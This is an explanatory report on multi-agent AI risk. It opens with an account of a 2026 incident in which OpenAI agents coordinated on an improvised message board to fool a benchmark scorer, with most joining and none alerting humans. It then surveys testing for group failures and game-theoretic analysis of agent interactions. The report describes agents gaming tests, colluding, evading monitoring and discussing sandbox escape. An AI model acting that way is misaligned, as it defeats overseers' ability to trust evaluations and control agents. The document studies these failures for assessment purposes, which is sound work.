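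Orders explain only part of this shift. The investigators had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason allowed per agent. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 25 as following a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but if the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to produce something useful.

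*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of autonomous misalignment, compares the companies' and investigators' differing accounts of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions, whereas METR emphasised their curiosity about the scorer. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct flag but believed the scorer also required the intended method. METR's and OpenAI's accounts fit together well, and Hugging Face had less evidence about what the agents wanted because it saw the attack from outside.

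A few agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### Where the coordination failed

The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They also had no comparison group, because they selected only transcripts from agents that used the board. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves, but not that organising made them more effective overall.

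The rules often failed in practice. One agent said it would take a risky action unless another vetoed it, then allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and prepared to change them back. Agents also complained of duplicated effort.

Bad information also spread. When some agents' environments began to restart, other agents announced patterns in the timing on very little evidence. One predicted a new wave of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the restarts did not come when predicted. Other agents debunked some of these forecasts. The belief about the scorer lasted longer, partly because agents could not see how their answers were scored until their runs were over.

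### What made it possible

The separation between the agents had failed, and so had the monitoring that should have caught their activity in time. But most of the tens of thousands of agents with the same opportunity never joined the board.

The agents that joined usually had a task they could not complete. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but doing so gave agents with different assignments a common aim, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them.

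The agents also had time and a shared place to write. OpenAI reports that the longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Agents could leave text for others to read in the shared software service, although it was not designed for communication.

Earlier experience probably mattered as well. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the same service asking others to upload a missing file, and by the next day agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI erased this message board when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but agents built another within three days. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. In rare cases, training reinforced the behaviour.

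Later experiments support parts of this explanation. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. This reproduces only the first step, and in easier conditions, because the agents in July had to find the channel themselves. The agents in the replication also gained little from coordinating, because none of the 233 that held a key opened the board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) comes closer to the July conditions, reporting that agents can coordinate through a shared store without being told to collaborate or that the store is shared.

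Another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), tested the role of training indirectly by telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate. These agents asked others for help much more often. The researchers rightly call this evidence crude, because telling a model about its training is different from training it.

The pattern has also appeared outside OpenAI's systems. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes how agents that seemed to be working on a web research benchmark exchanged messages on public wikis. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages on one German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 self-chosen names. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, since one agent can use several.

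### Swarm or tribe

Most commentators, including Axios in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), call the group a swarm, and some of the agents called themselves one too. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the word matters because a model's description of itself may affect what it does, and "swarm" suggests stupid or destructive behaviour as well as collective intelligence.

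The psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm, such as a flock of birds, respond to their neighbours without a leader or common plan. A tribe has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for the group, and institutions that outlast those members. Morris sees all of these in the agents' HOLD and VETO rules, risky experiments, and signed messages.

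Morris is right that "swarm" in this strict sense leaves out too much, since birds do not appoint recruiters or look up precedents. But many people use the word more loosely. In *Import AI 471*, for example, Clark (2026) uses "swarm" in the same sentence as a "culture of emergent cooperation", which is close to what Morris means by a tribe.

Parts of Morris's account go further than the evidence. Morris writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, but the transcripts only show that they used words such as "collective" and "peers". Morris also compares their attempts to alter records with how human communities manage their reputations, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer. The institutions were also new, since signing began only on the last day of the period studied.

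Another, simpler explanation for how quickly the norms appeared is that nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which had learned from human writing about teams, owners and vetoes. They could reproduce a familiar form of organisation without going through the steps by which Morris thinks human culture evolved.

In an AI-assisted essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao describes a wider dispute over the incident. At one extreme, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the agents as a civilisation that rose and fell. At the other, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf emphasised OpenAI's poor safeguards and argued that talk of "rogue" agents can obscure them. Rao separates three claims that this dispute tends to merge. The agents clearly made their own plans, and to a significant degree they organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own, since they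 were still trying to pass the test. This seems the best reading, and it does not assume that the group had a mind.

The choice between "swarm" and "tribe" still matters in practice, because a group that depends on leaders should be easier to stop. Early on 12 July, all eleven agents that the investigators' model had ranked as the attack's main coordinators stopped running, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. The drop therefore cannot show whether the group would have carried on without its coordinators.

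## Testing for failures that no single agent shows

Most group failures that researchers have studied are less dramatic than the attack on Hugging Face. For example, one agent passes on a mistake, or two agents follow conflicting rules. To test for such failures, an assessor needs to know what kinds exist, what they look like in the logs and how to provoke them.

### Sorting failures by the agents' goals

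*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same goals. A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals partly differ. Conflict here covers any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, so two agents that exhaust a shared service are in conflict even if neither is hostile. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

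Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information that only some agents have
- network effects, through which a small change spreads to the whole group
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour
- unstable dynamics, as agents keep adapting to one another
- a lack of trust or of credible commitments
- goals or abilities that arise only in the group
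- security threats that depend on there being several agents

The classification helps in choosing remedies. Agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other, so better communication or an agreed convention may be enough to fix miscoordination. These measures may not fix conflict, because an agent can understand the others perfectly and still gain by ignoring them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models improve, whereas more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

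The three categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion have no obvious place for plain error. If one agent misreads a number and four others faithfully build on it, they share a goal and their work fits together, but the result is wrong. An assessor who checks only for the three categories could miss this. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures of competence under the risk factors instead, and list the spread of errors among the network effects. The July 2026 incident also fits the categories awkwardly, because OpenAI did not want its agents to cooperate but had not set them to compete either.

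### Errors that spread

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Gradient Institute, describes an imaginary factory run by agents. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the shifts, and the logistics agent books trucks. Each agent after the first does its job correctly given what it received. A person might have questioned a tenfold jump, but agents often accept one another's output without checking it.

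Long chains can fail often even when every step is reliable. Suppose a job passes through 50 handoffs, and each has a 99% chance of preserving everything that matters. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the job arrives intact is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

A chain of about 50 handoffs, each 99% reliable, succeeds only about 60% of the time. If a check after each handoff caught four out of five errors, each handoff would be 99.8% reliable and the chain would succeed about 90% of the time. But the check will catch fewer errors if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it is checking.

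Hammond and colleagues tested a chain of this kind by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. Its accuracy fell gradually as the rewrites accumulated.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drift in one of its 15 simulated scenarios. An engineer agent interpreted a product report, a designer agent turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report and scored it from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (fabricated). Across five products with three runs each, the average scores ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Of the 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations and only two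 were fabrications, so an assessor who looks only for invented facts would miss most of them. Some of the exaggeration may come from the task, because a single agent writing an advertisement might exaggerate too.

A cascade appears in the logs as a claim that is unsupported by the material an agent received but that later agents repeat without checking the source. To test for cascades, the assessor can plant one wrong figure in an isolated copy of the system and count how many agents pass it on. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the error would cost and how long a human manager takes to trace it.

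### Conformity and deference to authority

An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others disagree, rather than because they gave it better evidence. Reid and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily. Each agent that conforms adds to the pressure on the rest, so a group can become confident in a claim that no member was confident in at the start.

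Huang and colleagues tested conformity by having a panel of agents judge a false news story. Seven agents searched popular outlets, where the story had many views and likes, and three searched specialist sources, where a correction had appeared. After five rounds of discussion, a summary agent wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs. The majority may have swayed the summary agent, but the popular sources may also have misled it on their own. Giving all the sources to a single agent would help separate these explanations.

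In another test, a moderator chose between two remedies for a faulty phone. Seven analysts favoured the wrong remedy and three engineers favoured the right one. The moderator started on the engineers' side but had changed sides by the final round in all four runs. The paper's other figures from this test are less reliable. In one condition, the paper reports that 72.5% of 16 judgments went with the majority, which is impossible, since 11 of 16 is 69% and 12 is 75%. The majority in that condition was also right, so following it was not a failure.

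Deference to authority is similar, but agents give too much weight to another agent's status rather than to the number who agree. Huang and colleagues set up five agents that worked in sequence on a treatment plan. One applied clinical guidelines and recommended the right plan, then a "senior clinician" with deliberately biased instructions recommended the wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then produced the final plan. When the prompts for these last two agents did not mention the clinician's status, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When the prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, the plan was wrong in all ten, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be wrong. Only the prompts differed, so the label almost certainly caused the change. But this was one pipeline, and others may be less sensitive to labels.

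The clearest sign of either failure is an agent that drops a correct answer after reading messages that contain no new evidence. Assessors can also compare how often agents challenge each other's messages and how often they elaborate on them, and check whether other agents respond to minority views.

To test for conformity, the assessor asks each agent a question alone, then asks it again alongside invented answers attributed to its peers. Raising the number of peers who agree on a wrong answer shows how much pressure the agent can withstand. To test for deference, the assessor keeps the argument the same and changes only the speaker's title. The speaking order is also worth varying, since early speakers can set the direction of a discussion.

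### Copies that make the same mistakes

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. It undermines the common safety measure of asking several agents and taking a vote.

Suppose five agents vote, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong on the same question is:

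10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four agents are wrong. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 5.8%. But if the agents always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Real groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all five agents share a blind spot that covers 10% of questions, and their errors on the remaining questions are independent. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time overall, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more copies cannot bring this below 10%, because every copy has the same blind spot. Adding a different model might, if it can answer those questions and the voting rule gives it enough weight.

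Logs from a live system are little help here because five agents that agree confidently look the same whether they are right or share a blind spot. The assessor needs test questions with known answers, and each agent should answer separately so that it can't conform to the others. If errors were independent, all five agents in the example would be wrong on about three questions in 10,000. If they are all wrong on 100 out of 1,000, their errors are clearly correlated. Some overlap is normal because some questions are hard for any model, so the assessor should run the same test on a group of different models for comparison.

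Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but warn that agents can express the same idea in different words. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, since they often have similar designs and overlapping training data. If the model that grades the answers shares the agents' blind spots, the test can miss their errors too.

### Confused roles and clashing conventions

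Agents with a common goal and accurate information can still get in one another's way. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent telling two others that demand for old games consoles is about to surge. The inventory agent orders a large number, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. The higher prices put customers off just as the stock arrives. Each response makes sense alone, but neither agent considers what the other will do. Testers can check for this weakness by having each agent predict the others' next actions and comparing the predictions with what happens.

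Role failures include duplicated work, tasks that nobody takes on and agents that abandon their assigned jobs. Huang and colleagues had one agent divide a market research report for a coffee shop among three workers, and asked GPT-5 to score the overlap. All 18 runs contained some duplication. It was worse when the workers could see the user's original request, probably because they then had their own idea of the whole job. Huang and colleagues conclude that moderately ambiguous instructions cause the most trouble. But their moderately ambiguous request also needed only two of the three workers, so the extra worker may have caused the overlap.

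In another test, by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o working alone asked the user what an ambiguous request meant. When they placed it in travel and trading pipelines, the front-end agent did not ask in any of the 12 runs. One pipeline picked a city called Springfield without checking which one the user meant. The group setting may not be the only cause, because the pipeline agents also had prompts that gave them a role to complete. A single agent with the same role prompt would have been a better comparison.

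A role change is not always a failure. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points while it waited for a slower picking agent. The packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never did with GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues counted every takeover as a failure, but helping a slower agent may be good for the warehouse. An assessor should therefore check whether the group's results got worse, as well as whether an agent left its role.

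Conventions can clash even when each one works well by itself. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. When an ambulance approached from behind, the American rules required drivers to move right and the Indian rules required them to move left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene to both models, which then chose their actions. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies of GPT-3.5 without this training blocked it in only two of 40.

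The result is convincing as a demonstration, but the experiment did not include pairs trained on the same country's rules, so we cannot rule out that the extra training itself made the models drive worse. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulation was simple and may not reflect real driving. Still, it shows that anyone choosing models faces a trade-off, because a mixture reduces shared blind spots but makes incompatible habits more likely.

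Agents that can talk may be able to settle such differences, though not always by themselves. Huang and colleagues asked three agents representing different cultures to plan a festival. One wanted a large performance at midday, when another insisted on silence. A summary agent scored how close they were to agreement. Without mediation, only one of three runs reached the target score within ten rounds, but all three did when the summary agent also proposed compromises. Mediation probably helped, but the result would be more reliable if an independent judge had scored the agreement instead of the agent that proposed the compromises.

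When conventions clash, the logs show two agents repeatedly taking the same incompatible actions while each follows its own instructions. The most direct test is to pair agents from different developers or departments before they meet in live use, and to include emergencies that leave them no time to negotiate.

### Competing interests and failed remedies

Huang and colleagues also tested agents that could gain at others' expense or that had a reason to evade a monitor. The table gives their main results.

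| Scenario | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for the same product | 15 | Prices rose or stayed high in 4 runs |
| Three agents queue for a cheap processor | 6 | In 4 runs, the first agent moved an ally ahead of a rival |
| Three agents must each claim a different task | 18 | All 3 runs failed when two of the tasks paid badly |
| One drone passes map information to another | 8 | Every run contained false reports, 72 out of 128 in total |
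| A supplier bargains with a buyer | 24 | The supplier took up to 68% of the available gain when it knew the buyer's budget |
| Five agents share a server | 9 | Demand exceeded capacity under all three prompts |
| Two agents try to get a hidden number past a monitor | 10 | No run succeeded |

These results show that the failures can happen, but most samples are too small to establish how often. If a group fails in three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Likewise, if all ten attempts to pass the hidden number fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Some measures are also broad. The drone test counted every wrong value as a false report, so it may have mixed up mistakes with deception.

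Several fixes based on instructions failed. Agents still left unattractive tasks to others after being told that the whole project would fail if a task went unclaimed. On the shared server, telling agents to prioritise avoiding overload over their own work reduced excess demand but did not eliminate it. The medical agents deferred to the clinician despite the warning about authorities, and the moderator followed the majority even though it had initially preferred the right remedy.

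Changing the rules or the flow of information worked better. Two agents shut out the third less often when there was an $80 fee for moving another agent up the processor queue. Hiding the user's request from the workers reduced duplicated work, and the mediator helped the festival planners agree. These tests were just as small, so an assessor should treat such remedies as promising and retest them in the system being assessed. Other proposals, such as requiring a panel to publish a minority report, remain untested.

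The conference version of the study, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot by themselves prevent these failures. That is plausible, but the experiments tested only a few prompts, not the full range of safeguards. Huang and colleagues also write that agents may continue to collude after a warning, but none of their three pricing conditions included a warning. A web summary by Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025) lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may fail less often or in different ways, so the scenarios are now more useful than the percentages.

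### Designing the tests

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, so that failures first appear where they can do little harm. Assessors begin with simple simulations, then move to a realistic but isolated copy of the system, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full use with monitoring. If results from a later stage contradict earlier ones, assessors should find out why before continuing. A successful pilot can be misleading, because the extra supervisors may correct problems that would go unnoticed in full use.

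A simulation should use the agents exactly as the organisation plans to deploy them, with the same models, prompts, tools and memory. Assessors should run it many times, because the same starting conditions can lead to different results. They should also test whether rewording the prompts, while keeping their meaning, alters the group's behaviour, and repeat the tests whenever a model is updated.

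Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and real use, but they give no formula for choosing the factor. The method also fails when the simulation produces no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. It is safer to start from the highest failure rate consistent with the results, which is about 1% at 95% confidence after 300 independent runs without a failure.

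A failure rate also needs a baseline. Reid and colleagues suggest four: a single agent, a human team, the best possible result where known, and the system's own past performance. The single agent is especially important for finding group failures. If it makes the same mistake as often with the same information and instructions, interaction is probably not the cause. Several of the experiments by Huang and colleagues lack this comparison.

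Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, helps find problems that are too rare to appear in ordinary runs. Testers can add a faulty agent, give agents contradictory goals, withhold important information or cut off a tool halfway through a task. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the red team independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet. Red teaming can reveal how a group of agents fails, but not how often it will fail in normal use, because the testers chose the conditions.

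Assessors usually need a language model to search long logs for signs of failure. They should compare its judgements with those of human readers on a sample, and repeat the comparison after any major change to the system. They should also be cautious about agents' explanations of their own behaviour, which may not reflect how the agents produced their output.

These methods assume that one organisation controls all the agents. Even then, as Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Testers choose the inputs for a single-agent test, but in a group an agent receives inputs from other agents, which may contain errors or pressure that the testers never tried. Some failures also arise only from the combination of agents. The two driving models could each pass a test on their own country's rules and still block the ambulance together.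 Five voters that each score 80% could form a panel that is wrong 5.8% of the time or one that is wrong 20% of the time.

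## Describing the agents' situation as a game and finding its equilibria

A test can show that a group of agents fails without showing whether any of them had a reason to act differently. In the shared-server test by Huang and colleagues, for example, better instructions might reduce the overload. But if an agent that asks for less loses out, each principal would gain by changing its own agent's instructions back, and the improvement would not last. An analyst can check for this by describing the situation as a game and looking for its equilibria.

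### Five modelling choices

The analyst first decides who the players are. The candidates are each running copy of an agent (an instance), the model it runs on, the company that provides the model, and the principal. Checking for a Nash equilibrium means asking whether any player would gain by changing its strategy alone, so each player should be able to change its strategy independently. Two principals who write their own instructions are separate players, even if their agents run on the same model. But if the provider decides how both agents behave, neither agent can switch alone, so the analyst should not treat them as separate players.

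When principals are the players, their strategy may simply be the choice of a model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, matched six models against one another in every combination. An analyst can read such results as a payoff table for principals choosing a model.

The next step is to specify the actions each agent can take. Some agents have only two, such as retrying at once or waiting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents can bid any amount for part of a fixed capacity. An agent that bids x, when the others' bids add up to y, receives x/(x + y) of the capacity and pays x. A short list of actions makes a game easier to solve, but it may leave out the one that agents actually use.

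The analyst also has to establish what the agents know, since they can only act on that. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied seven small language models that competed for a resource without knowing its capacity or the number of competitors. Such agents cannot work out a fair share, so a game in which everyone knows the capacity would be the wrong model.

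Payoffs should reflect what each player is trying to achieve, such as completed tasks or money, minus costs such as fees and delays. An agent's instructions may also give some weight to the group. Hao and colleagues write this kind of payoff as a weighted average:

payoff = α × own result + (1 − α) × group result

A purely selfish agent has an α of 1, and an agent that counts only the group's result has an α of 0.

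The players may meet once or repeatedly. If they meet repeatedly, they can reward or punish earlier behaviour, which can make cooperation worthwhile. The analyst needs to check the agents' instructions as well as how often they meet. Yao and colleagues found that agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium, even though they played many rounds. When the prompt did not say whether to plan ahead, the agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

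### Solving the capacity game

Suppose the two agents in the capacity game meet once, know all the payoffs and choose between restraining and grabbing without seeing each other's choice. The table gives agent A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by grabbing. Grabbing is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to grab. Each then gets 1, but would get 3 if both restrained.

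The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses when its members each pursue their own payoff:

price of anarchy = best possible total ÷ total in the worst equilibrium = 6 ÷ 2 = 3

Some researchers invert this ratio. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) divides the equilibrium total by the best total, which would give 1/3 for the capacity game. Under this convention, a lower number means a greater loss.

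The result also depends on whose payoffs are included in the total. Suppose two agents in the bidding game of Yao and colleagues each value the whole capacity at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each, but their payoffs rise to 0.9. The operator receives the bids, so if its revenue is included, the total is 2 in both cases. Yao and colleagues count only the agents' payoffs, whereas Trivedi and colleagues include the auctioneer's revenue.

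Researchers often calculate the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, so it guarantees a limit on the worst-case loss rather than forecasting the actual loss. Trivedi and colleagues studied markets in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt and the winner pays its bid. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them to make a profit, so the most suitable agent may lose. In theory, this can waste up to 37% of the achievable value. In a simulated market of 110 models, the typical loss was 0.8%, because several models were usually good enough to compete for each prompt. The loss was 5.1% in a small market where one strong model faced three weaker ones and the researchers looked for a bad equilibrium.

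Small changes to the payoffs can change the equilibrium. Suppose each agent in the capacity game has the weighted payoff above, and the group result is the average of the two agents' original payoffs. Grabbing is then dominant only if α is above 0.6, and restraining is dominant if α is below 0.2. Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. An analyst who cannot tell whether α is 0.5 or 0.7 should solve the game for both values.

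Many games also take more steps to solve. In the traveller's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues include in their benchmark, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the player with the lower price gains at the other's expense. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4 and is sometimes worse, so a rational player rules it out. The same reasoning then rules out $4 and then $3. Both players end up with $2, although they could have had $5 each. This solution requires each player to expect the other to reason the same way at every step, which is a stronger assumption than the capacity game needs.

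### When one model advises many players

Agents that interact may be taking advice from the same source, and this can change the equilibrium. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers of AI models as the players. Each provider advises many clients, who follow its advice in separate games against randomly chosen opponents. A provider does not know who advises a given opponent, and its payoff is the combined payoff of its clients.

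The paper's main example is a social dilemma like the capacity game, but with losses. Two clients who cooperate lose 2 each, and two who defect lose 4 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Independent players would all defect and lose 4 each. If one provider advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%, then in the only equilibrium the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so they would mainly hurt each other by defecting. In this equilibrium, they lose 2.3 on average, while the small provider's clients lose 0.4.

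The same shares have a similar effect in the capacity game. The large provider's clients restrain and the small provider's clients grab, which gives these average payoffs:

large provider's clients: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

small provider's clients: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Everyone gets more than the 1 that independent agents would get, and the price of anarchy falls from 3 to about 1.04. The only change is who makes the decisions. But the result depends on the large provider's size. If its share fell below half and its rival's clients all grabbed, the provider would do better by telling some of its own clients to grab.

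Shaki and colleagues prove that shared advice makes no difference in a one-off game if each provider serves only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers. An assessor should therefore find out whether any provider advises several parties to the same interaction.

If one does, its size may help or hurt its clients. The larger provider's clients do worse in the social dilemma but better in a game that rewards whoever chooses with the majority. In a third game, a prize goes to groups of exactly four matching choices. A provider that controls four of the ten positions earns 12.25 per client, one that controls five earns about 10, and one that controls a single position earns nothing. When the game repeats, providers can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone, even though they cannot directly see which provider caused a deviation.

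In their analysis, Shaki and colleagues assume that clients always follow the advice and that each provider maximises its clients' combined payoff. They present this as a possible future and say that companies typically optimise today's models to help each user individually. For now, it seems safer to treat the instances or their principals as the players, unless there is evidence that a provider steers its model's behaviour across many users.

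### Estimating payoffs from simulation

In the capacity game, the payoffs are given. In a real system, nobody may know how much an agent gains by retrying aggressively, because this depends on the other agents, the workload and chance. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates the payoffs from simulations instead. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on the method, which proceeds roughly as follows:

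1. Choose a few strategies. For language-model agents, these might be different prompts, different models or simple rules such as "wait a minute before retrying".
2. Simulate each combination of strategies many times and record every agent's payoff.
3. Put the average payoffs in a table.
4. Find the equilibria of the table.
5. Search for a new strategy that would do better against an equilibrium. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

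An equilibrium can disappear when the number of agents changes, as Wellman and colleagues show with bidders in a series of auctions. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its purchases. When three bidders all bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that switches to 50% earns 44.2, and one that switches to 70% earns 28.9, so bidding 30% is an equilibrium. With five bidders, each earns 37.6 when all bid 30%, but a bidder that switches to 50% earns 39.2, so the added competition means that bidding 30% is no longer an equilibrium. An analyst should therefore simulate the number of agents that the real system will have, or at least check how the result changes as the group grows.

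The equilibria of games among language-model agents can sometimes be found without experiments. Yao and colleagues, for example, described the equilibria of their games mathematically from the payment rules. Experiments are necessary when the payoffs are unknown, or when the question is whether agents will actually play the equilibrium. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that experiments are always required because the models are too opaque for analytical methods.

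The number of simulations grows quickly. If 10 agents can each choose among 4 strategies, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. But if the agents are interchangeable, it matters only how many choose each strategy, not which ones do. For n agents and k strategies, the number of combinations is then:

(n + k − 1)! ÷ [n! × (k − 1)!]

If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, so 10 agents with 4 strategies have 13! ÷ (10! × 3!) = 286 combinations instead of 4^10 = 1,048,576. At 100 runs per combination, the analyst needs 28,600 runs instead of about 105 million.

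Agents that run on different models or have different tools may not be interchangeable. If there are two types with five agents each, the analyst can still treat agents of the same type as interchangeable, which gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 combinations. For larger groups, Wellman and colleagues describe ways to approximate a game with many players using one with only a few. One study analysed markets of up to 216 agents using games with four or six players.

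Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less work than finding one. To test whether all ten interchangeable agents would keep restraining, the analyst needs only four of the 286 combinations. Everyone restrains in one, and a single agent switches to a different alternative in each of the other three.

### Sampling error and approximate equilibria

Every number in an estimated table is uncertain. Suppose an agent's payoff varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4, and the analyst runs each combination 100 times. Each average has a standard error of 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is:

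√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

In the capacity game, an agent gains 2 by grabbing when the other restrains. This gain is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent gains only 1 by grabbing when the other also grabs, and the evidence for this gain is much weaker, at about 1.8 standard errors. The analyst would need about 400 runs per combination to establish the smaller gain equally well.

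In large tables, some comparisons will also look significant by chance. With 10 agents and 4 strategies, there are 1,320 comparisons between two strategies that one agent could choose while the others stay the same. If no strategy were better than another, about 66 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Wellman and colleagues demonstrated the resulting errors with 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 samples per combination of strategies, they found many false equilibria, which gradually disappeared as they increased the number of samples to 1,000.

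Because of this uncertainty, analysts usually look for an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. The regret of a set of strategies is the most any player could gain this way, and it is zero in an exact equilibrium. If both agents restrain in the capacity game, the regret is 2, so this outcome is a 2-equilibrium. The term therefore means little unless ε is small compared with the payoffs. One way to choose ε is to estimate what it would cost a principal to change its agent's strategy, since a smaller gain would not be worth pursuing.

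If every estimated payoff is within 0.5 of its true value, an exact equilibrium of the table has a true regret of at most 1. General guarantees of this kind are often very cautious. In an example by Wellman and colleagues with 20 samples per combination, the guarantee allowed estimation errors of up to 5.63, too large to be useful. They then used bootstrapping, which meant randomly resampling the existing data and recalculating the payoffs 50 times. This put the regret at no more than 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true regret was 0.01. But bootstrapping cannot correct for a biased simulation. If all the runs use the same prompt wording, for example, the results don't show how the agents respond to other wordings.

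### Several equilibria

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and the analyst then cannot predict what will happen just by solving it. Suppose the capacity game changes so that the service crashes if both agents grab, giving each a payoff of −1 instead of 1. An agent now does better by restraining if the other grabs. In two of the equilibria, one agent grabs and the other restrains, for a total payoff of 5. In a third, each agent chooses at random and restrains one time in three. The service then crashes in four out of nine meetings, and the average total is 2.

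The price of anarchy is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 if the analyst includes the random equilibrium and 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 otherwise. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the agents can take different roles. Two copies of one model with the same prompt have no basis for deciding which should hold back, so they may well crash the service often. A queue number or a public record of whose turn it is could solve this.

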